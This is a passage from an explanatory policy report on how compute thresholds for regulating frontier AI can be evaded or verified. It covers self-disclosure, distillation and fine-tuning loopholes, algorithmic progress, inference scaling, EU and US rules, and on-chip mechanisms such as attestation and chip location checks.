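Self-disclosure avoids the problem of scattered sites, because a developer knows how much compute it used across all of them. A regulator that relies on it can still miss a powerful model if the developer gives a false figure or none at all, or if an honest developer has nothing to declare because the model took less compute than the threshold. Auditors could catch a false figure, but they can't help with a capable model trained below the threshold.

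### False and mistaken figures

Even an honest developer must decide which compute to count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) counts only each model's final training run and leaves out the experiments that led up to it. A developer may also use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger. The EU AI Act settles part of this in its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles. As Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, the total includes compute used for anything done before release to improve the model, including generating synthetic data, fine-tuning and pre-training (the main stage, when the model learns from a very large body of text).

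These choices matter most near a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and labels the estimate speculative. If the true number were about 1.5 times as high, the model would be right at the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch's table gives no compute figure for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3 Pro. Outsiders therefore have little to compare a declaration with, and might not notice if a developer understated its compute by a factor of two.

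Declarations rely mainly on the threat of a penalty. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected registration comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. SB 53, as signed in 2025, allows California to seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that understated its compute to stay outside the law would be liable for the reports it failed to publish, but the state would first have to discover the understatement. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets much larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying the Commission with incorrect information is one of the grounds for a fine.

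A regulator is most likely to learn of a false or missing disclosure from a whistleblower. SB 53's special whistleblower protections are for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Engineers who schedule training jobs, and who know how many chips a run used, may have to rely on general employment law. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include whistleblower protection, but only three provide for rerunning part of a declared workload to check the declaration.

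An auditor with access to the company could check a disclosed compute figure against the number of chips, the hours they ran and the electricity bill. The cloud provider's records would be an independent source for rented chips, but for chips the company owns, the auditor would be comparing the company's records with each other. Ansari describes a proposed scale of four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest level, which its proposers say is not yet feasible, includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

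In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom could not independently check a compute figure. UK law does not require developers to report, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. New York's registration statement will not make such checks possible, because it does not require a compute figure.

Developers currently have fairly little reason to lie about how much compute they use. Passing the American threshold mostly obliges them to publish documents, and the big companies publish similar ones anyway. A treaty that banned training runs above a threshold would give them more reason to lie, because reporting an honest figure could end the project.

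### Three routes under a threshold

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos described three ways to build a more capable model without passing a compute threshold, leaving aside compute spent when people use the model.

A developer can fine-tune an existing model, meaning train it further on selected data. If the original run used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the fine-tuning used 4 × 10^25, neither step passes 10^26 but the total does. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent as much compute as pre-training and barely changes general ability, so Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only when it is large enough to be disguised retraining. They set the cutoff with a scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors fall as compute rises. In the one they use, errors are proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They treat a 2 percent drop in errors as the smallest that is clearly not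 chance. That drop requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original compute, and they round the extra 14.4 percent up to a cutoff of 15 percent.

The EU, California and New York all count compute used in later fine-tuning, which mostly stops developers from using it to stay below reporting thresholds. Executive Order 14110, which left open whether such compute counted, has been revoked. The rule is harder to apply to a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, since it may not know how much compute the first developer used.

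The next route is to reuse a stronger model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to about ten times, though their evidence is mixed. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, only a 2.5-fold reduction. Another model, MiniMA, learned from Meta's LLaMA2-7B with 50 times less compute. Some of their other examples are models with about a tenth of the teacher's parameters, which does not mean they were trained with a tenth of the compute. They also cite reinforcement-learning methods in which a new agent that learned from earlier ones needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and went on to beat it.

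A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model and say that its success depends on whether regulators check reports thoroughly and look for unreleased models. California covers part of this case by requiring its largest developers, but not smaller companies, to send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally.

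The AI Act's rule on synthetic data helps less than it seems to, because it counts the compute a teacher model uses to generate the text but not the compute used to train the teacher. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A teacher that uses 100 billion parameters per token and generates a trillion tokens would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the student model's total, or 2 percent of the European threshold.

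Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a student model should be subject to the same rules as its teacher whenever the teacher was above the threshold, or that the threshold should be ten times lower for reused models. Either rule would cover a company that distils its own model and discloses it. But a regulator cannot easily tell from a finished model what it learned from, so both rules rely on the developer's disclosure. They would also be hard to apply when the student's developer collected the teacher's answers without permission.

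A developer can expand a trained model by adding new, untrained parameters and training the larger version. It learns faster than a model trained from scratch because part of it already works. Pistillo and Villalobos give compute savings of 20 to 76 percent, citing experiments on small models. Starting from a model half the size saved 45 percent for one language model and 23 percent for another. The 76 percent saving came from an image model. If the savings held for very large models, a run of 10^26 FLOP would shrink to between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would probably count both stages towards its threshold, but it would not adjust for the saving.

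### A better model from a smaller run

A developer can fall below a compute threshold without trying to. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each full generation of its GPT models, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

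Epoch attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage after pre-training. Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From September 2024, new methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the test.

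This is a serious problem for the 15 percent rule. In the illustration, post-training costs 10 percent as much as pre-training, so the rule would ignore it, although it makes up for $180 million of missing pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos derived their rule from a formula for pre-training, and that formula does not describe the newer methods. Counting the post-training compute would raise the total by only a tenth, so it wouldn't help much.

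Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release a model quickly and had neither the time nor the data to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thought that post-training could not keep growing at the same pace for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. It also thought that OpenAI had probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. If so, a regulator that counted a company's total research compute would have seen an increase, while one that counted only final runs would have seen a fall.

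### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate, about a threefold reduction each year. The estimate covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out the methods behind GPT-5.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of sixfold. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability number for each model, and assumed that

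C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the models that set new records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

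The uncertainty is very large because k comes from only three families of four models each. Two of the families give yearly factors of four and five, and the third gives 20. With statistical error, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones and got a factor of about nine. They left out distilled models because the compute in the final run does not reflect what the teacher contributed. That is reasonable in a study of algorithms, but a regulator needs to know how little compute anyone can use to reach a given capability, and distillation is one of the methods that needs the least.

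MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) addresses that question more directly. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and tracks the least compute used so far to reach each level of capability. The median fall in compute across levels is 16-fold per year, while an average weighted by the author's judgement is 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Newer models may score higher on public tests partly because their developers trained towards them, which would make these rates look too high.

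If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in 1/log10(r) years. The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today.

| Yearly fall | Estimate | Time to fall tenfold | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
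| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The last figure is hard to believe. It would mean that a run the size of Pluralis-8B, which volunteers completed mostly on consumer chips, could match one of today's largest models within two years. Rates measured over a few months, while developers were adopting a new method, probably won't hold that long. But even at the slowest rate, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below the American threshold almost at once and reach the European one in about two years. If distillation saves a factor of ten, it equals 1.3 to 2.1 years of ordinary progress at the two lower rates.

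Site monitoring starts to fail at about the same time. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 33,000 H100s. If compute requirements fall sixfold in a year, the same capability would then take only about 5,500, which is below the 10,000 or so at which satellites start to miss data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as models need less compute. Tracking new chips from the factory should work for longer because officials follow each chip individually, though it becomes more expensive as more people are able to break the rules. Scher and Thiergart conclude that officials must either monitor more compute each year or monitor a large amount from the start. They also warn that AI systems may take over research on algorithms fairly early, which would make compute requirements fall faster.

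Governments could lower the thresholds to keep up. MIRI's draft treaty sets low thresholds from the start, banning training above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring it above 10^22, which would cover even a run as small as INTELLECT-1. But lower thresholds apply to many more developers. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 that had passed 10^24, but hundreds of models above 10^23. A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because the compute used in the largest runs is growing about fivefold a year. Many of the models it covers will no longer be exceptional, while the best models below it become more capable every year.

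### How much warning a threshold gives

Supporters of thresholds can still argue that the largest runs come first and so give governments some warning. If the first model with a capability used N times the threshold, and the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of r each year, the warning lasts log(N)/log(r) years. A first model trained with less than the threshold gives no warning. Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the American threshold. That would give about a year and a half of warning if the compute needed falls threefold a year, 11 months if it falls sixfold and five months if it falls 60-fold.

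The argument therefore depends on the most capable models coming from the largest training runs, and the evidence for this at 10^26 FLOP is weak. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of these models used less than about 6.3 × 10^25. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

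Grok 4 also did poorly for its size. It scores 147.4 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score using the same method as Ho and colleagues. OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, scores 147.3. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scores 150.0 and used about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2 and used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/86 of Grok 4's total. The margins of error on these scores overlap, so the exact order could be wrong, but the scores don't show the lead that so much more compute ought to bring.

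The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP does much better. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 all exceeded it, and comparable models trained with less compute came later. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 4 × 10^24 FLOP three months after Anthropic released it. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in just under six months, using less than a tenth of the compute. In both cases, a regulator using this threshold would have had a few months' notice before the comparable model appeared.

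Both of the cheaper models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The gap is wider on some tests. Open models were about seven months behind on one that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. These figures concern general ability, and a specific ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, could spread to open models faster or slower than the average.

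Four months is enough time to test a new model and warn the people most exposed to a particular danger, such as the operators of vulnerable software, but it is too short for legislation. California will review its definitions only once a year, so between reviews a capability could spread from models that developers must report to models that they need not. Epoch AI similarly expects open models that run on a personal computer to offer any new frontier capability in less than a year.

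Lawmakers could define the threshold by performance instead. An early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, regardless of how much compute it used. The AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and change the threshold to reflect better algorithms. A performance threshold works best for open models, which officials can download and test on the day of release. If a developer kept a capable model trained with little compute to itself, it would have to test the model and report the result, so the regulator would again depend on self-disclosure.

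## Inference scaling and later training

A model may solve problems it would otherwise fail if it can reason for longer or try the same problem many times, so anyone who tests it has to decide how much compute it may use. This inference scaling adds nothing to the training compute that current laws measure. Developers also keep training their models after the first large run, and the laws count most of that later training.

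### Where the extra capability comes from

Reinforcement learning follows pre-training. The model attempts problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the attempts can take much of the compute, as it did in Prime Intellect's distributed run of 2025.

After training ends, the developer or a customer can still get better results without changing the weights, for example by having the model reason for longer. Each token takes roughly the same amount of compute, so a model that writes ten times as many reasoning tokens uses about ten times as much. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces a chart that OpenAI published when it introduced its o1 model in September 2024. The chart shows that the model's score on a difficult mathematics test rose with the compute used for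 reinforcement learning and with the compute used on each question.

Another way is to try many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 96 percent chance in thirty. Extra attempts only help if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a computer program with good tests and hard for a business plan. They also don't help with problems that the model can never solve.

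A user can also run many copies of a model at once, with one copy handing parts of the work to the others. Extra agents don't always help. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions an earlier test on open mathematical conjectures in which neither an agent that could delegate work nor access to an archive of papers improved on a basic agent with few tools.

### One model on two budgets

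Tests from September 2026 show how much the budget can matter. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved as of August. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

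Epoch then let the same pre-release version of Astra try again, often with more money. Over all attempts it solved 5 of the 68.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |

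The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Epoch spent about eleven times as much to get two and a half times as many solutions. Another 172 attempts at other problems produced no solutions. The comparison doesn't cleanly measure inference scaling, because Epoch also varied the agent's setup and the number of tries, and it doesn't count the extra attempts towards the model's score. But each of the three additional problems cost more than $300 to solve, so the standard budget would have cut those attempts short.

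A regulator that knew only Astra's training compute would have had the same figure for both results. The extra compute was also small compared with training. At $2 an hour, the whole $220,000 Epoch spent would have rented H100s for 110,000 chip-hours, about 1/700 of what a 10^26 FLOP run needs. The true figure could differ by several times because Epoch measured its spending at the prices model companies charge customers, but no plausible correction would bring it near a threshold.

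Others have since solved more of the problems, bringing the total to 17 of the 68 by October 29, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. In September, Epoch had complained that AI companies disclose little about how they get their mathematical results, including how much inference compute they use. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a company has a better model or just used more compute.

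### What the laws count

The European rules are the most detailed. The AI Act's recitals count compute spent on improving a model "prior to deployment". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same logic, failed attempts in reinforcement learning seem to count too.

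| Compute spent on | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts | Unclear |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Unclear |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Does not count | Unclear |
| Answering users' requests | Does not count | Does not count |

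The Commission also excludes research that improves a model only through lessons that humans learn from it. This exclusion may become awkward as AI agents do more of the research, because humans will no longer be the only ones learning from it.

Developers must estimate total training compute before they start pre-training. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they must keep checking it throughout the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed the threshold or will pass it. A developer that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training would have to notify the Commission if it later added 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The guidelines allow a 30 percent margin of error, so a developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 for a model that is already slightly over the threshold. The guidelines also count every operation equally, whether the chips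 train at 8-bit or 16-bit precision.

It is less clear whether training after release counts toward a model's compute total. The recital mentions only compute used before deployment, but the Commission's guidelines treat all later development by the same company as part of the same model and expect the company to keep monitoring the total. This suggests that later training counts, although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

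Another company that improves the model has much more freedom. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it takes on a model provider's duties only if its modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, and even then it mainly has to document what it changed. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5, the open Chinese model, a company could use about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning without becoming a provider. That is a large amount, since post-training used only a tenth as much compute as pre-training in Epoch's example of the newer methods.

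Raising or lowering the threshold would not bring inference into the count. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the 10^25 figure, though experts and EU governments had urged it to (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's rules, the revoked American executive order and the UK's emerging voluntary code, and finds that none attaches any duty to inference.

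### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Toby Ord's essay is the best-known statement of the problem. He starts from estimates that ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Taking a value in between, he suggests the rule of thumb

effective compute = training compute × (inference multiplier)^0.7

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute would be far below both the European and American thresholds, but it would perform like a model well above them. Matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take about 700 times the usual inference.

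The exponent is uncertain, and one of the two studies behind it concerns board games. At the low end of Ord's range, the same 10,000-fold increase would bring the model only to 10^26. The gains also depend on the task. Ord expects the largest gains on problems with checkable answers and on those that take people a long time. The Erdős problems fit both descriptions well, so Epoch's results come from an area where inference scaling should do unusually well.

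Lawmakers could try adding inference compute to the threshold, but Ord thinks this would turn a rule about dangerous objects into a rule about how people use them. His arithmetic also suggests that the total would mostly reflect a model's popularity. For a model trained on 10^13 tokens that writes 1,000 tokens per answer, he estimates that total inference compute passes training compute after about 10 billion answers. (Generating a token takes roughly a third as much compute as training on one, so 30 billion is probably closer.) A popular chatbot could reach that number in a month or so by answering ordinary questions, while someone who used a million times the normal compute on one dangerous question would barely affect the total.

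Ord tentatively suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models whose developers have trained them to make good use of extra inference. This would catch DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, which fall below the European threshold on Epoch AI's estimates. But reasoning training is now common, so the lower threshold would gradually become the main one. It would also require defining which models benefit from extra inference, which is harder than setting a compute threshold.

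Ord wrote in early 2025, when news reports suggested that pre-training models much larger than GPT-4 no longer brought worthwhile gains. Companies have since trained larger models, which weakens his premise, though Grok 4's unimpressive results for its size suggest that he wasn't far wrong. Another objection is that many techniques stop improving results after a certain amount of inference. Ord acknowledges this but points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Since these are different models, some of o3's improvement over o1-mini must have come from training.

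Training-compute thresholds can still work as a first filter. By Ord's own formula, a model trained with more compute outperforms a smaller one given the same inference budget, so a threshold still identifies the models that deserve most attention. Ansari accepts this and wants thresholds alongside controls on how people use models. But thresholds don't help with a wealthy user of a smaller model, who can pay for more inference and may get better answers than an ordinary user of a larger one.

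### Using inference to train the next model

Ord thinks the effects would be different if companies used the extra inference in their own training programmes. His example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017. A search that looked many moves ahead made the model play better than it could without search. DeepMind trained the model to imitate the stronger play, then repeated the process with the improved model. Within 72 hours the program won 100 games to zero against the earlier version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days the model could play at about professional level without search.

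Nobody knows how far this would work for language models. If it did, the gains would be in the weights, and the compute would count towards the European total as compute spent generating private training data. Ord says that the EU's threshold only leads to oversight once a company deploys the model there, so a company could improve its best model a great deal without outsiders knowing. The Commission's guidelines are somewhat stricter, since a company that plans to sell a model in the EU may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, but a company that kept the model for its own use might never have to. Ansari cites legal work arguing that the AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but says that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties would apply to inference.

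California goes further by requiring its largest developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that catastrophic risk includes the chance that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Officials would learn from the summaries what risks a company sees in its internal models, but not how much compute it uses to run them.

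### What the quick measures would show

Someone who needs a lot of inference can rent chips and run a model on them, or pay a model company for each request. If they rent chips, the cloud provider has the same billing records as for a training run, but a thousand agents working on one problem look much like a service answering a thousand customers. A classifier that distinguishes training from inference would not help, because both workloads are inference. Inference is also far easier to split across providers than training, because separate attempts don't need to exchange data. A customer could send ten attempts to each of ten providers without losing speed.

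If customers pay per request, the model company can see more of what they are doing, since it processes the text. Ansari points out that customer checks for training suit a few large, identifiable buyers, while inference arrives as huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than counting chip-hours does. Ansari rates twenty tools for governing inference and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. But this assumes that the company serving the model cooperates and that its users aren't very capable. None of the twenty would be adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one author's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

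Site monitoring would be no better at showing what a data center's power is used for. Inference also doesn't need to be as concentrated as training, so a company can spread it over many ordinary sites. Ord concludes that tracking the largest data centers will become a worse way to track the best models.

Self-disclosure could cover inference fairly cheaply if lawmakers asked for the right figures, and the most useful would be the inference budget for each safety test. A developer could truthfully report that its model failed a dangerous task at $300 per attempt, while a customer with $1,400 might succeed. Regulators could require developers to test at several budgets and report whether results were still improving at the highest one.

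### Why large operators stay visible

Large-scale inference needs a lot of chips. Suppose someone runs a model in a data center with 10,000 H100s, about the largest that satellites might miss. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and the chips reach 10 percent of their peak speed, the site could generate about 5 million tokens per second. That would support 100,000 agents writing 50 tokens per second each. If every task needed 100 times the usual inference, the site would support only 1,000 agents. Ord makes the same point about new models in general, and adds that stolen or open weights are worth less if the thief or user has to pay for that much inference.

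How reassuring this is depends on the danger. Replacing a large workforce or running a huge number of automated cyberattacks would take so many chips that the operator would probably be one of the companies that already own most of the world's supply. Designing a single weapon or finding one serious software flaw might take only a few good answers, and hidden sites or a few cloud accounts are enough to produce those. Astra's solutions to the Erdős problems, for example, cost between $47 and $1,384 each.

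Ord says that a commercial frontier model usually takes more compute to run than to train, but he gives no company's figures, and his comparison leaves out experiments. If he is right, the big companies have a lot of inference capacity they could redirect. A company with a million chips serving customers could use 10,000 of them on one research problem for a month without any visible change in its permits, power use or published training figures.

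## What on-chip mechanisms would add

When a company diverts 10,000 chips from its customers to a private research problem, the only thing that changes is what the chips compute. On-chip mechanisms would collect evidence from the chips themselves, so they could in principle cover machines that no cloud provider rents out and no satellite has found. They work only if the chipmaker builds in the right functions and the owner can't fake the chip's reports.

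The table lists the main proposals with Ansari's ratings from April 2026. "Near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without new research, "requires R&D" means it looks possible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only an idea.

| Mechanism | Signal or effect | Case it helps with most | What it leaves out | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Signed report of the chip's identity and software | In-house training by a firm that wants to prove something | Work spread over many chips | Near-term for commercial use, requires R&D against states |
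| Location check | Signed reply that a server times | Chips moved to an undeclared facility abroad | What the chip computes | Near-term in software |
| Metering | Signed count of operations | In-house and split runs | Which chips worked together, and on what | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licence | Chip slows or stops without a new key | Any large run, including decentralized ones | What a licensed chip computes | Requires R&D |
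| Limits on links | Chip refuses fast connections outside its group | One large unauthorised cluster | Training with little communication | Speculative |
| FlexHEG guarantee processor | Second processor that records or blocks work | State-run training under an agreement, and inference | Chips built without one | Requires R&D |

### Attestation

Most of the other mechanisms depend on attestation, because a figure the owner could have typed in is just self-disclosure. Nvidia already sells a version of attestation in its H100. It fuses a secret key into each chip at the factory, and the chip starts up only with firmware that has a valid signature. The chip can then sign a report of its identity and firmware, and someone elsewhere can check that the report came from a genuine H100. Nvidia designed this for cloud customers who share machines with strangers. A developer could use something similar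 to prove to a regulator that a model had passed a particular safety test, without handing over the model.

The H100 version protects work on one chip at a time, but a frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips. Nvidia has indicated that later generations will cover groups of chips. Ansari thinks the technique suits small, bounded jobs until whole clusters can attest together. Secure hardware also has a poor record. Researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, an earlier feature for running code in a protected part of a processor.

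Standards are missing too. In his talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the CNAS report, argued that much of the technology more or less exists, but that governments can't mandate it or make agreements about it without precise specifications. Attestation also helps only when a company wants to prove something or the law requires it to report, because the company can otherwise leave the function off.

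### How a location check works

The location check is the closest to use, and the physics behind it is simple. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 400 km there and back, so the chip is within 200 km of the server. In general,

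maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A detour or a slow reply makes the chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer, so each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server. With several servers, the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap.

Brass and Aarne examine this method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They estimate that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Ansari estimates that their network would have "several dozen" landmark servers. GPS would be far more precise, but a cheater can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment.

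The formula has one loophole because radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a careful regulator would use 300 km instead of 200. But internet traffic takes indirect routes. One message from Moscow to New York covered about 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. In Brass and Aarne's experiments with real timings, the strict limit seemed likely to fail chips that were reasonably close to a server, perhaps more than half the time. A looser limit would pass more honest owners, but it would also make it easier for an owner with a fast private cable to cheat.

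Detecting smuggling is easier than finding a chip's exact position, because the regulator only has to rule out certain countries. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip there would need about 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, even if signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan, even if the traffic took a roundabout route. The check is much weaker near a border. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, and a chip's owner could delay its replies until both cities were possible locations. IAPS suggests setting a firm time limit, so that a slow reply never counts as proof that the chip is in an allowed country.

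Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judges that this kind of check could be working within about a year, but notes that it reveals little while chips are in transit or storage. She suggests using it as a first screen, followed by a video call or an on-site inspection when something looks wrong. That would suit BIS, the export-control office, which has a small budget and outdated technology.

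For the five hard cases, the most useful signal may be a chip's failure to respond. If a distributor in Malaysia buys 10,000 chips and none of them ever responds, an official with a registry of sales knows whom to ask. The chips might be broken, in a warehouse or deliberately offline, so a lack of response is only a reason to investigate. The check also can't show what a chip is computing, so it wouldn't reveal that Google was training a model in Iowa, or that a run was split among four honest American cloud providers.

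### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of location verification for exported chips, but the bill has become looser since it was introduced. The original text, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. A House committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In its May cost estimate, CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, still listed audits and legal attestations as alternatives to location trackers. CBO expected the work to require ten extra staff and $12 million over 2026 to 2031, several times what Brass and Aarne expect the servers to cost.

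The act also avoids requiring the more forceful mechanisms. *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill, quotes a clause that bars interpreting the act as requiring functions that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That would rule out requiring expiring licences or chips that shut down in the wrong country.

According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act by November 11, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. The version congressional leaders approved for the final package in early December had changed little, according to Eastland, and would require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence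 bill every year for half a century.

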